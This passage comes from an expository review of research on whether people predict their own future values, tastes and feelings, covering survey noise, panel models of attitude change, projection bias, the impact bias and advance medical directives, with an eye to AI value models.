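People can mispredict their life satisfaction without mispredicting their preferences. A 25-year-old might expect her satisfaction to be 8 in five years because she expects a promotion, then answer 6 at 30. She may have been wrong about getting the promotion, or she may have got it and found that she no longer cares much about status. Only in the second case was she wrong about what she would want.

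Schwandt points out that the German panel cannot separate these causes, and that they can lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who overestimates her future income will save too little, while someone who overestimates how much she will enjoy a given income may save too much or put too much into her career.

Some evidence suggests that major events explain only part of the errors. Among people who had full-time jobs when they made their forecast, 52% of those who later became unemployed fell short of it, but so did 44% of those who did not. Among single people, getting married made almost no difference (48% against 49%). Schwandt also found a very similar age pattern after adjusting for events such as layoffs, divorce and bereavement. But surveys miss much of what happens to people, so these results do not show that the remaining errors come from changed preferences.

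People may also change what they mean by a given rating. If someone's standards rise between the ages of 35 and 40, she could be as satisfied as she predicted and still give a lower rating. Schwandt had to assume that this does not happen. He saw no plausible reason why it would produce the age pattern he found, but he did not rule out that it matters. Such a change would be important for a value model, because the standards by which people judge their lives are close to what this field means by values.

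### Beliefs about people in general

People might be better at predicting how others change than how they themselves will change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 American adults how much people change on average between the ages of 15 and 90 in 25 characteristics, including personality traits, health, income and self-esteem. The researchers then estimated the real average changes from eight panels covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

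Across the 24 characteristics compared, people's beliefs were fairly accurate. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the net change between ages 15 and 90, and at 0.55 with total movement, which counts every rise and fall. With so few characteristics, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.82.

Participants underestimated change in all five personality traits relative to other characteristics. For example, they rated conscientiousness as one of the most stable characteristics, but its total movement in the panels was the fifth largest of 32 variables. People's ratings and the panel estimates were on different scales, so Wright and colleagues put both on a common scale on which the average characteristic scores zero. On such a scale, if people underestimate change in some characteristics, they must overestimate it in others. The study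 therefore shows that people think personality is more stable than it is compared with things like health and self-esteem, but it cannot show that they underestimate change overall.

The study's instructions asked about the average person, so it did not test self-forecasts either. Someone can know that most people become more conscientious and still expect to stay the same. Wright and colleagues argue that asking about the average person should have made change easier to recognise, since people usually expect others to change more than themselves. If so, self-forecasts of personality would be even less accurate, but only a study that followed individual forecasters could confirm this.

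None of the 25 characteristics was a value in Schwartz's sense. The closest item in the panels was the importance of religion, which people in the survey did not rate. It was about a third of a standard deviation higher at 90 than at 15, and it changed the least in total of the 32 variables. If other values are similar, their averages may change slowly with age, although individuals could still change a lot in either direction.

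### Has anyone checked forecasts of values over a decade?

Several studies have asked people to forecast their own values but have not checked those forecasts later. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) surveyed 934 people across four studies, most of whom rated how important each value had been in the past, was now and would be in the future. Younger participants saw concern for others (such as equality and helpfulness), personal success (such as wealth and power) and openness (such as creativity and adventure) as becoming more important over time. They expected little change in values such as tradition and obedience.

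These forecasts look doubtful even before anyone checks them. In Schwartz's theory, concern for others and personal success are opposed values. Studies that Foad and colleagues cite found that opposed values tend to move in opposite directions when people's values actually change. Participants over 35 seemed to recognise this, as they saw personal success becoming less important and concern for others more important, relative to their other values. They may have learned from experience that they cannot pursue everything at once, or their circumstances may have changed.

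Foad and colleagues also found that asking people about their future values can change how they rate their present ones. In one study, some students rated their past, present and future values, and others rated only their present values. On a scale from −1 to 7, the first group rated the present importance of openness at 5.02 on average, and the second group rated it at 4.03. Researchers who want to measure change from a present rating should therefore ask for it before mentioning the future, as Molouki and colleagues did.

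Neither Guo and Spina nor Gutral and colleagues went back to their students to check the ten-year forecasts. No published study appears to have asked people to forecast their own values and then checked with the same people a decade later. The longest direct test of value forecasts lasted one year.

The clearest finding from studies that went back to the same people is that they expected more improvement than they experienced. This was true of American students, American adults under 50 and young Germans. Where the published figures allow a comparison, people's forecasts predicted their later answers no better than their present answers did. It is less clear whether people expect too little change. The students did on most measures, but the life satisfaction results depend on how one counts the people whose forecasts were accurate, and single best guesses are not enough to answer the question.

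No one knows whether any of this holds for values over ten years. The people who predicted their future values for the 2013 study had all reached their ten-year date by 2023, so anyone who can still contact them could check those predictions.

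## How much of the change that surveys record is real?

Scoring a forecast against a person's later answer treats that answer as correct. But people who answer the same question twice within two weeks often give different answers, even when nothing about them has changed. They may be tired, read the question differently, or hesitate between a 6 and a 7. Some of the "actual change" in the student studies and the household panels must be this kind of inconsistency.

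### How far people seem to move when nothing has changed

Retest reliability is how closely two answers to the same question agree when too little time has passed for real change. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which is 1 when the answers agree perfectly. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 1 on both occasions and that nobody has changed. The variance of the difference between a person's two answers is then

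$$1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r).$$

With a reliability of 0.8, the difference between a person's two scores has a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the average absolute difference is about 0.5. The average person therefore appears to have changed by half a standard deviation of the scores, although nobody has changed. Someone who correctly predicted no change would seem to have underestimated how much she would change.

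Noise has a similar effect when people do change. Suppose their true positions move with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average true movement is 0.40, but the average recorded movement is 0.64. People who predicted their own true changes exactly would still appear to underestimate the change by nearly 40%.

In the student studies, the ten-item personality questionnaire was the only measure on which predicted change did not fall short of recorded change. At the two-week reliabilities that Molouki and colleagues report, noise alone would make the average person appear to change by 0.31 standard deviations on that questionnaire and 0.51 on the five-item one. Noise could therefore explain why predicted change fell short on the five-item questionnaire but not on the ten-item one.

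The students' memories also fit this explanation. Students made each forecast or recollection in the same sitting as they rated their present selves, so a bad mood could lower both ratings and leave the difference between them unchanged. Actual change is the difference between ratings from two sittings, so it is more exposed to noise. Both predicted and remembered change were smaller than actual change, as we would expect.

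However, this is a reason for caution and doesn't refute the finding. Only the four-month study used the ten-item questionnaire, which students answered on a seven-point scale, while the five-item questionnaire used a slider from 0 to 100. On the seven-point scale, students had to record a small expected improvement as either a whole point or no change. The paper gives no reliability for the values questionnaire or the quiz.

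Noise probably can't explain all the change in the one-year study either. The published averages imply that the changes in students' overall personality ratings had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The five-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80, so noise alone would produce that much change only if the ratings themselves had a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is very large for an average of five traits on a 100-point scale.

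Over longer periods, researchers can estimate noise and real change together by comparing correlations across different intervals. Replication Index's *personality over time a historic review* (2021) does this for religious values, using a correlation of 0.75 between answers one year apart and 0.60 between answers twenty years apart. If true positions keep a fraction s of their correlation each year, then

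$$0.75 = \text{reliability} \times s \quad\text{and}\quad 0.60 = \text{reliability} \times s^{20}.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s<sup>19</sup> = 0.8, so s is about 0.988 and the reliability is about 0.76. People's true positions would then correlate at about 0.79 over twenty years, much higher than the 0.60 between their answers. But the calculation assumes that changes accumulate at a constant rate. If people tend to drift away from their usual position and come back, these estimates are wrong.

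### Do people keep their new answers?

A third answer from the same person helps to show whether a change lasted. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used this idea to compare two models of how attitudes change. One of their examples is a survey question about whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work.

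In the settled dispositions model, each person i has a fixed tendency U to answer the question in a certain way. Temporary influences ν, such as a news story or a misread question, push the answer at time t away from it:

$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}.$$

In the active updating model, people start from their last answer, and whatever moves them becomes part of their new starting point:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}.$$

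Suppose a woman gives an answer of 4 on a ten-point scale and an answer of 8 two years later. The active updating model predicts another 8 in the third survey. The settled dispositions model predicts a 6, because both earlier answers are equally good evidence of her usual position. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\,y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta\,y_{i1}.$$

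Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer. φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled, and closer to 1 if people update and the survey measures their views well.

They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 was the better choice, so there was no evidence of lasting change. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

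One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three surveys, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given their new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as their estimate of how many people had lastingly changed their minds.

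That estimate is probably too low. If x of the 257 people changed for good and all repeated their new answer, while half of the others repeated theirs by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, which gives x = 37. This is about 1.6% of the sample, still a small share over two years.

Some changes were more likely to last than others. All six questions about gay rights showed evidence of updating, during years when many political leaders changed their position on gay marriage. Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, lasted more often than changes in private attitudes. The evidence of updating differed consistently by age for 22 questions, and for 14 of these it was stronger among people aged 30 or younger. For political ideology, there was no evidence of updating among people over 30.

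φ was highest for the question about confidence in the federal executive branch, and was 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first and second surveys. People could have judged the new administration by the same standards as the old one, so even a lasting change in their answers need not mean that their values changed.

Noise also makes φ hard to interpret, because it pulls the estimate toward 0.5. Suppose everyone's true position changes between surveys, every change lasts, and the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the first survey has a reliability of 0.8 and the amount of noise stays the same, φ is about 0.62, the value Kiley and Vaisey found for the abortion question. A φ only slightly above 0.5 could therefore mean that a few people changed a lot or that everyone changed a little. The method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone by the same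 amount, because the constant α absorbs it. This makes it a poor guide to whether a society's average is moving.

A second test by the same researchers, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), gave stronger support to the settled dispositions model. They fitted models to all three answers instead of only predicting the third, and analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 data sets from the 183 questions. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The settled dispositions model fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions, and the active updating model did so for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

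The 536 results come from the same people answering the same questions, so they are not a fresh sample. Splitting the panels also left fewer people in each analysis, which makes rare changes harder to detect. The method doesn't estimate how many people changed.

### What longer panels show

Four years may be too short to detect slow change. Someone whose position moves by 0.05 standard deviations a year will have moved by only 0.2 after four years, which is well within ordinary noise, but by a full standard deviation after twenty.

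Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar characteristics, using six long panels from five countries. Some of the panels followed people for decades. Lersch modelled each person's answers with a separate straight line, which could rise, fall or stay flat. This model was the best choice for 297 of the measures, and a model in which people have settled dispositions was the best for 112. Active updating, in which people start again from their last answer, was not the best choice for any measure in the form that Kiley and Vaisey had tested. Lersch concluded that people continue to change in lasting ways throughout their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

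The two sets of findings are closer than they first appear. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that most questions in the 2020 study also showed some lasting change, and that about a quarter of Lersch's measures showed none. They argue that counting how many questions show any change is the wrong approach, because a large enough survey will detect even a trivial amount. They instead measure how much change contributes to the differences in people's answers:

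$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C)+V(D)},$$

where V(C) is the share of the variance that comes from people's individual trends, and V(D) is the share that comes from stable differences between people. If trends account for 7% of the variance and stable differences for 65%, ω is 7/72, or about 0.10. The remaining 28%, which the measure leaves out, is noise and temporary change.

Across 609 questions from seven surveys, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. It was very low for religious identification and views on gender roles, but life satisfaction was among the few subjects with values above 0.20. The no-change baseline may therefore predict many attitudes more accurately than it predicted life satisfaction in the German and American panels, if people answer both kinds of question about equally consistently.

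Values in Schwartz's sense seem to show a similar mixture. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed four broad groups of values, including openness to change, in two German panels from 1999 to 2017. About 45% of the variance was within individuals over time, but individual trends explained only about 5% of the variance. Most of the movement within individuals therefore did not follow a steady trend, and may have been, for example, noise, temporary reactions to events or changes that later reversed.

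But 5% of the variance is more movement than it sounds. If a person's score rises in a straight line by h over the whole period, its variance around her own average is about h²/12. For this to equal 5% of a total variance of 1, h has to be about 0.77. Trends that account for 5% of the variance would therefore typically move people by about three-quarters of a standard deviation over the 18 years, or somewhat less if the surveys were few and far apart. Noise alone produces a similar difference, typically 0.63 standard deviations, between two answers with a reliability of 0.8.

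Even a real trend may be of little use to a forecaster, who has to estimate it from a few noisy answers. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, tested this on several questions from a British household panel. Allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of answers the model had not seen. An assistant with several old answers from a user might therefore predict better by averaging them than by projecting a trend from them, at least for attitudes like these.

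Averaging works well if people have settled dispositions, but its success would not prove that they do. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, describe a different form of updating that produces exactly the same data. In their model, everyone starts with the same disposition. Each new answer is pulled toward the average of all the person's earlier answers, and chance influences weaken slightly as answers accumulate. Someone who happens to give high answers early tends to keep giving them, so to a survey researcher she appears to have a fixed disposition.

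No statistical test on the answers alone can separate these two explanations, however many times the survey repeats the question. This doesn't matter for forecasting as long as nothing interferes, because both models give the same predictions. Their predictions differ if someone deliberately pushes a person's early answers upward. The push has no lasting effect if her disposition is fixed, but some of the effect persists if she builds on her past answers.

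### Which changes should count?

Developers who train a system on people's choices also need to know whether a change in those choices reflects what people value. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Two answers from the same person disagree more often than that. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will answer the same question differently on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

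People were less consistent when the choice was harder. Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. People were more consistent when seven of the features favoured the same patient than when four favoured each. They were less consistent if they took more features into account. This suggests that the instability was not all due to carelessness, since a person who sees good reasons on both sides can easily choose differently on another day.

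To see how instability affects AI models, the researchers divided participants by how consistent their answers were and by how much their apparent decision rules changed between sessions. They compared the 153 people who were unstable on both measures with the 147 who were stable on both. A neural network trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together. However, that model made more errors for all groups.

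Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that varies at random. But if the amount of random variation stayed constant, errors would be equally common soon after training and later. For the unstable group, errors became more frequent as people made more choices after those used for training, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the four tests. Something about their decisions was changing over the two weeks, though it could have been their attention as easily as their moral views.

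Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgment that develops with experience and reflection, from morally arbitrary ones caused by things like fatigue. They argue that an AI system should follow only the legitimate changes. The two can be hard to tell apart. Over the sessions, the participants with the most consistent answers relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, in which case developers should prefer their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later choices the better guide.

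Both explanations predict the same choices, so a record of choices can't show which is right. Checking whether the change lasted doesn't help either. A person who takes a shortcut out of boredom may keep using it in every later session, while someone who sincerely reconsiders may change her mind again a week later. The three-wave tests can detect lasting change, but they can't show whether a change is legitimate.

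The study's design makes it possible to estimate part of the noise. Participants saw each of the six repeated pairs twice in every session, and sessions averaged about 22 minutes. Someone who chose patient A and then patient B within that time had probably not adopted new values. If people contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions days apart, the data would show little sign of real change. The published measure of stability combines both kinds of repetition, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

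To find out why people changed, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting their reasons as well as their choices. They asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared the replies with the weights inferred from their choices. The two differed most for participants with the most consistent answers, who tended to report using more features than their choices reflected. Asking for reasons could still help identify tired or distracted participants, but people's accounts of their own decisions would need checking too.

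## Why do people mispredict their own tastes?

Noise makes people look like worse forecasters than they are, but it can't explain errors that depend on how someone feels when making the forecast. People who have just eaten lunch, for example, choose different snacks for next week than people who are hungry. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they will.

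### The formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, set out the standard model. The utility a person gets, u(c, s), depends on what she consumes, c, and on her state, s, such as how hungry she is or what she is used to. If her state is s′ now and will be s later, she predicts

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-a)\,u(c, s) + a\,u(c, s').$$

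The first term is the utility she will really get, and the second is the utility she would get if her tastes stayed as they are. The weight a ranges from 0, where she predicts perfectly, to 1, where her forecast matches the no-change baseline.

Suppose a hungry woman is ordering dessert before dinner. On a scale from 0 to 10 she would enjoy it at 8 now, but after dinner she will enjoy it at only 2. If a = 0.4, her forecast is

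$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4.$$

She knows that she will want the dessert less after dinner, but she still expects to enjoy it 2.4 points more than she will.

In the model, a person's forecast always lies between their present and future tastes, so people correctly predict which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. If this is generally true, a system could improve a user's forecast by moving it further from her present taste.

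### Hunger and ownership

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. They could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The delivery was also due at one of these two times, which made four groups of 50. The table shows how many people in each group chose an unhealthy snack.

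| State when choosing | For delivery when hungry | For delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 44% |
| After lunch | 56% | 26% |

(Some accounts give 42% instead of 44%, but the paper's count is 22 people out of 50.)

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their choices. If the two groups who were in the same state both times showed their true tastes, hungry people choosing for after lunch should have picked unhealthy snacks 26% of the time. They picked them 44% of the time, about a third of the way from 26% to the 78% for people who were hungry both times. This gives an a of about 0.35. For people choosing after lunch for a hungry afternoon, a is about 0.42. Both values are rough because the formula describes utility, not the share of people who choose something.

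When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, 62% to 82% of the people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while at most 8% switched the other way. I estimate from the published percentages that about half of the participants had chosen an unhealthy snack in advance and about 83% took one on the day.

Read and van Leeuwen do not attribute this switch to misprediction. Even people who were equally hungry on both occasions switched, though they could have predicted their later desire from their present one. They may have wanted their future selves to show self-control that they would not exercise in the present. An assistant that treated the advance choices as forecasts would have been wrong about more than a third of the participants, although many participants may never have meant them as forecasts.

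Later research on hunger has been inconsistent. According to *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024), some studies find that hungry people choose more indulgent food and others find no effect. The paper is more about immediate choices than forecasts, but it is relevant because projection bias over hunger can only appear where hunger changes what people want.

Owning something also changes how much people value it. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug asked for $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one offered $1.85. The researchers then rewarded each group for accurately guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both guesses correspond to an a of about 0.45. These guesses were about other people, but in another experiment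 people also underestimated the price they themselves would ask once they had a mug.

### Do people make the same mistake with their own money?

Projection bias can lead people to buy too much even if their errors are equally large in both directions. Suppose a coat is worth $100 to a woman over the winter, but its value feels like $140 on a cold day and $60 on a warm one. If a = 0.5, she values it at $120 on cold days and $80 on warm days. At a price of $110 she should not buy it, but she will on the first cold day. At $90 she should buy it but won't on a warm day, though she can correct that mistake when the weather turns cold. Mistaken purchases are usually harder to undo. An assistant that places an order whenever its user asks for something could accumulate the same one-sided errors.

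Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this mistake in orders of cold-weather clothing. If customers judged their future tastes correctly, ordering on a cold day should not make them more likely to regret the order. The researchers estimated that when the order date was 30°F colder, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher. Their model of the orders implied an a of about 0.5.

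The effect is small and has other possible explanations. Cold weather may attract customers who were never very keen on the item. Customers may also expect a colder winter than they get, in which case they mispredict the weather rather than their tastes.

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, studied more than 40 million vehicle transactions and considered both projection bias and salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out at the moment. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* favours a similar explanation to salience for household appliances. It reports that air conditioner sales were higher on hot days, while weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on it. Shoppers also searched less intensively for air conditioners when it was hotter. Heat may remind people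 of other hot days, in which case they are not necessarily wrong about what they will like.

### When people expect too much change

Some forecasts err in the opposite direction. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) tested whether people could predict how their liking for something would change with repeated exposure. In the version described in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (Loewenstein and Schkade, 1997), participants ate ice cream or plain yogurt on eight consecutive days while listening to music. At the start they predicted how they would feel about the experience over time, then rated it each day.

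People who ate ice cream expected to enjoy it less over time, and they did. People who ate yogurt expected the same, but they came to like it more, or at least to dislike it less. Projection bias can't explain the yogurt eaters' error, because under projection bias a forecast lies between a person's present and future tastes, and they predicted a change in the wrong direction.

The changes that individuals predicted had almost no correlation with the changes they experienced. Noise may explain some of this, but it doesn't explain why the yogurt eaters were, on average, wrong about the direction of change.

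People also expect to tire of snacks faster than they do. In a study by Itamar Simonson, students who chose snacks for three classes at once picked more variety than students who chose each snack on the day. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein repeated the experiment and found that students who had planned for variety often regretted it. One explanation is that people imagine eating the three snacks in quick succession and forget the days in between. *Is variety the spice of life?* points out that, if so, the error should shrink when the servings are close together.

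Loewenstein and colleagues mention unwanted sound as a possible exception to their model. People seem to expect to get used to it, but tend to become more irritated.

### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The tendency to overestimate both is called the impact bias.

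Wilson and Gilbert (2005) attribute the bias partly to focalism, which means thinking too much about one event and too little about everything else that will be happening. Football fans who imagine their team winning, for example, forget the work deadlines that will also be on their minds.

People also mispredict their tastes because they underestimate their ability to come to terms with bad news. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies in which people failed to allow for the mental processes that soften such experiences, which they called the "psychological immune system". In one study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting tenure or being refused it. Their forecasts averaged 5.9 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale. Among people who had already been through the decision at the same university, those with tenure averaged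 5.2 and those without it 4.7.

The forecasts and the outcomes came from different people, and only 20 of those who reported outcomes had been refused tenure. The 0.5-point difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that tenure had no effect on happiness.

### Does the question create the bias?

In most of these studies, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. When that time comes, they rate their general happiness without any mention of the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people misunderstand the prediction question and predict how they will feel while thinking about the event.

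To test this, they questioned students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. Some students predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording barely changed the forecasts. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a nine-point scale either way.

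After the election, how accurate the forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the question. When people rated their general happiness, McCain supporters were much happier than forecast (g = 1.44, where g is an effect size very similar to d), and Obama supporters were less happy (g = 0.48). When the question was about Obama's victory, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

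Forecasts correlated at 0.89 with feelings about Obama's victory but only at 0.30 with general happiness. The first figure somewhat overstates the forecasters' accuracy because it combines both candidates' supporters, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's would be happier about the result.

In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the forecasting question. Of those who had answered the general version, 75% to 81% said they thought it was about the election. The misunderstanding was also easy to reduce. In a study of exam grades, some students first predicted how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. They then predicted greater general happiness after a disappointing grade than other students did (5.14 versus 4.33 on a nine-point scale).

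Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the intensity of their feelings by g = 0.55, but the size of the error depended on how and when researchers asked about the actual feelings:

- 0.80 for general feelings after a delay;
- 0.37 for feelings about the event after a delay;
- 0.16 for general feelings immediately after the event;
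- −0.01 for feelings about the event immediately after it.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Their corrections raised the estimate for feelings about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from −0.01 to 0.50 immediately afterwards. Each estimate rests on only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change it a lot.

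Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), disputing most of the recoding and reporting a new experiment on timing. People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article and rated how bad they felt, averaging 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after two questions about how it was written, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate for feelings right after reading, but poor after a two-minute delay.

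The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later. They disagree about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself, and the evidence is too limited to settle the question. A more recent review, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), still calls the evidence for forecasting errors mixed and suggests that differences in how researchers measure emotions may be part of the reason.

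### How adaptation explains both errors

Impact bias and projection bias can occur together, although they seem to contradict each other. Someone who fails to foresee how far she will adapt can expect an event to change her feelings more than it will (impact bias) and also expect her tastes to change less than they will (projection bias).

Suppose a healthy man rates his quality of life at 0.9, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. With his present habits and expectations, he would rate life with a serious illness at 0.2. Once he was used to the illness, he would rate that life at 0.6. If a = 0.5, he forecasts a rating of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

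| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Change in his quality of life | 0.9 to 0.4, a fall of 0.5 | 0.9 to 0.6, a fall of 0.3 |
| Change in how he rates life with the illness | 0.2 to 0.4, a rise of 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6, a rise of 0.4 |

He overestimates the change in his quality of life by 0.2 and underestimates the change in how he rates the illness by the same amount.

Real ratings show a similar gap. In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who were not patients rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. This gap matters to anyone who must decide in advance which treatments to accept. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and patients may use the scale differently.

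Researchers have tested some of these explanations. Making the scale more precise widened the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings, which counts against the idea that patients just use the numbers differently. Prompting healthy people to think about adaptation sometimes brought their ratings closer to the patients'. Prompting them to think about the rest of life, which should reduce focalism, lowered their ratings of illness further. Failing to foresee adaptation therefore seems to matter more than focalism when people predict what illness would be like.

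Studies that followed the same people over time also found errors. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be in a year, with and without a transplant. Those who received one overestimated the quality of life they later reported, and those who did not underestimated it. Adaptation is a weaker explanation for the underestimate, because these patients had already had time to get used to their illness. They may have overestimated how long their disappointment at not getting a transplant would last.

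Adaptation is often incomplete. Loewenstein and Schkade describe a 1978 study in which 29 people paralysed in accidents within the previous year rated their happiness at 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.82 for a control group. Many people find that difference surprisingly small, but a system that assumed full adaptation would predict no difference. Nobody had recorded these people's forecasts, so the study can't show how wrong those forecasts would have been.

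Ratings can also miss changes that appear in people's choices. In an experiment by Read and Loewenstein, some people had just held a hand in ice water, some had done so a week earlier, and some never had. All three groups rated the pain about equally. But when the researchers offered money to endure more of it, those who had never felt it were the most willing to accept, and those who had just felt it were the least willing. A value model built only from the ratings would have shown no difference between the groups.

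As with life satisfaction, a higher rating does not show that a patient's values have changed, since she may have found new ways to get what she always cared about.

### Which errors could a model correct?

Errors caused by temporary states are the best candidates, because they pull forecasts toward the present. If a system knows a, it can rearrange the formula to recover the future taste:

$$u(c,s) = \frac{\text{forecast} - a \times \text{present taste}}{1-a}.$$

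For the woman ordering dessert, this gives (4.4 − 0.4 × 8) / 0.6 = 2, which is correct. But the system gets about 2.9 if it assumes a is 0.3, and 0.8 if it assumes a is 0.5. The correction also turns a random error of one point in her forecast into an error of about 1.7 points. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the value of a probably differs between states, so an estimate based on hunger may not apply to addiction or illness.

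The system also needs to know the user's state both when they make the forecast and at the later time it covers. Hungry people overestimate how much food they will want later and people who have just eaten underestimate it, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's forecast would make the first group's forecasts more accurate and the second group's less accurate.

People's forecasts of their general mood after a major event are usually too extreme, and a system could move them toward the person's ordinary mood. The system can avoid part of this error by making clear which feeling it is asking about, which is simpler than correcting the answer afterwards. Healthy people usually rate life with a serious illness too low, but the right adjustment depends on the illness and on how far people adapt to it. Reports from people who live with the condition would help set the adjustment.

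People's errors in predicting how repeated exposure will change their tastes don't follow a single rule, so a correction that improves one forecast could make another worse. People correctly predicted that they would tire of ice cream but wrongly predicted that they would tire of yogurt. Their preference for variety may suit servings a few minutes apart but not a week apart.

None of these studies estimated *a* for lasting values such as security or tradition. Even with a good estimate, a system would need to know the person's future state to apply the formula. It can safely assume that a person will be full after dinner, but to correct her forecast of how much security will matter to her in ten years, it would first have to predict whether she will have children, lose her job or live through a war.

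## What do medical choices made in advance show?

Doctors sometimes have to act on a forecast of what a patient would want, because the patient is in a coma or has severe dementia and can't decide. Some patients have left an advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want or refuse. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets requirements for adults in England and Wales who want to refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. They must specify the treatments and circumstances in writing, state that the refusal applies even if it shortens their lives, and sign the document in front of a witness.

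Someone who signs a directive may mean it as an instruction rather than a forecast, just as the office workers who ordered fruit for the following week may have. But part of the case for following a directive is that it still matches what the patient would want. Researchers can test whether it does as long as the patient can answer questions.

### How stable are people's wishes about treatment?

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people about their treatment preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 articles with enough data to measure stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much more change. It covered 25 studies of 5,711 patients, which lasted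 up to six years. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their preferences or their broader goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain.

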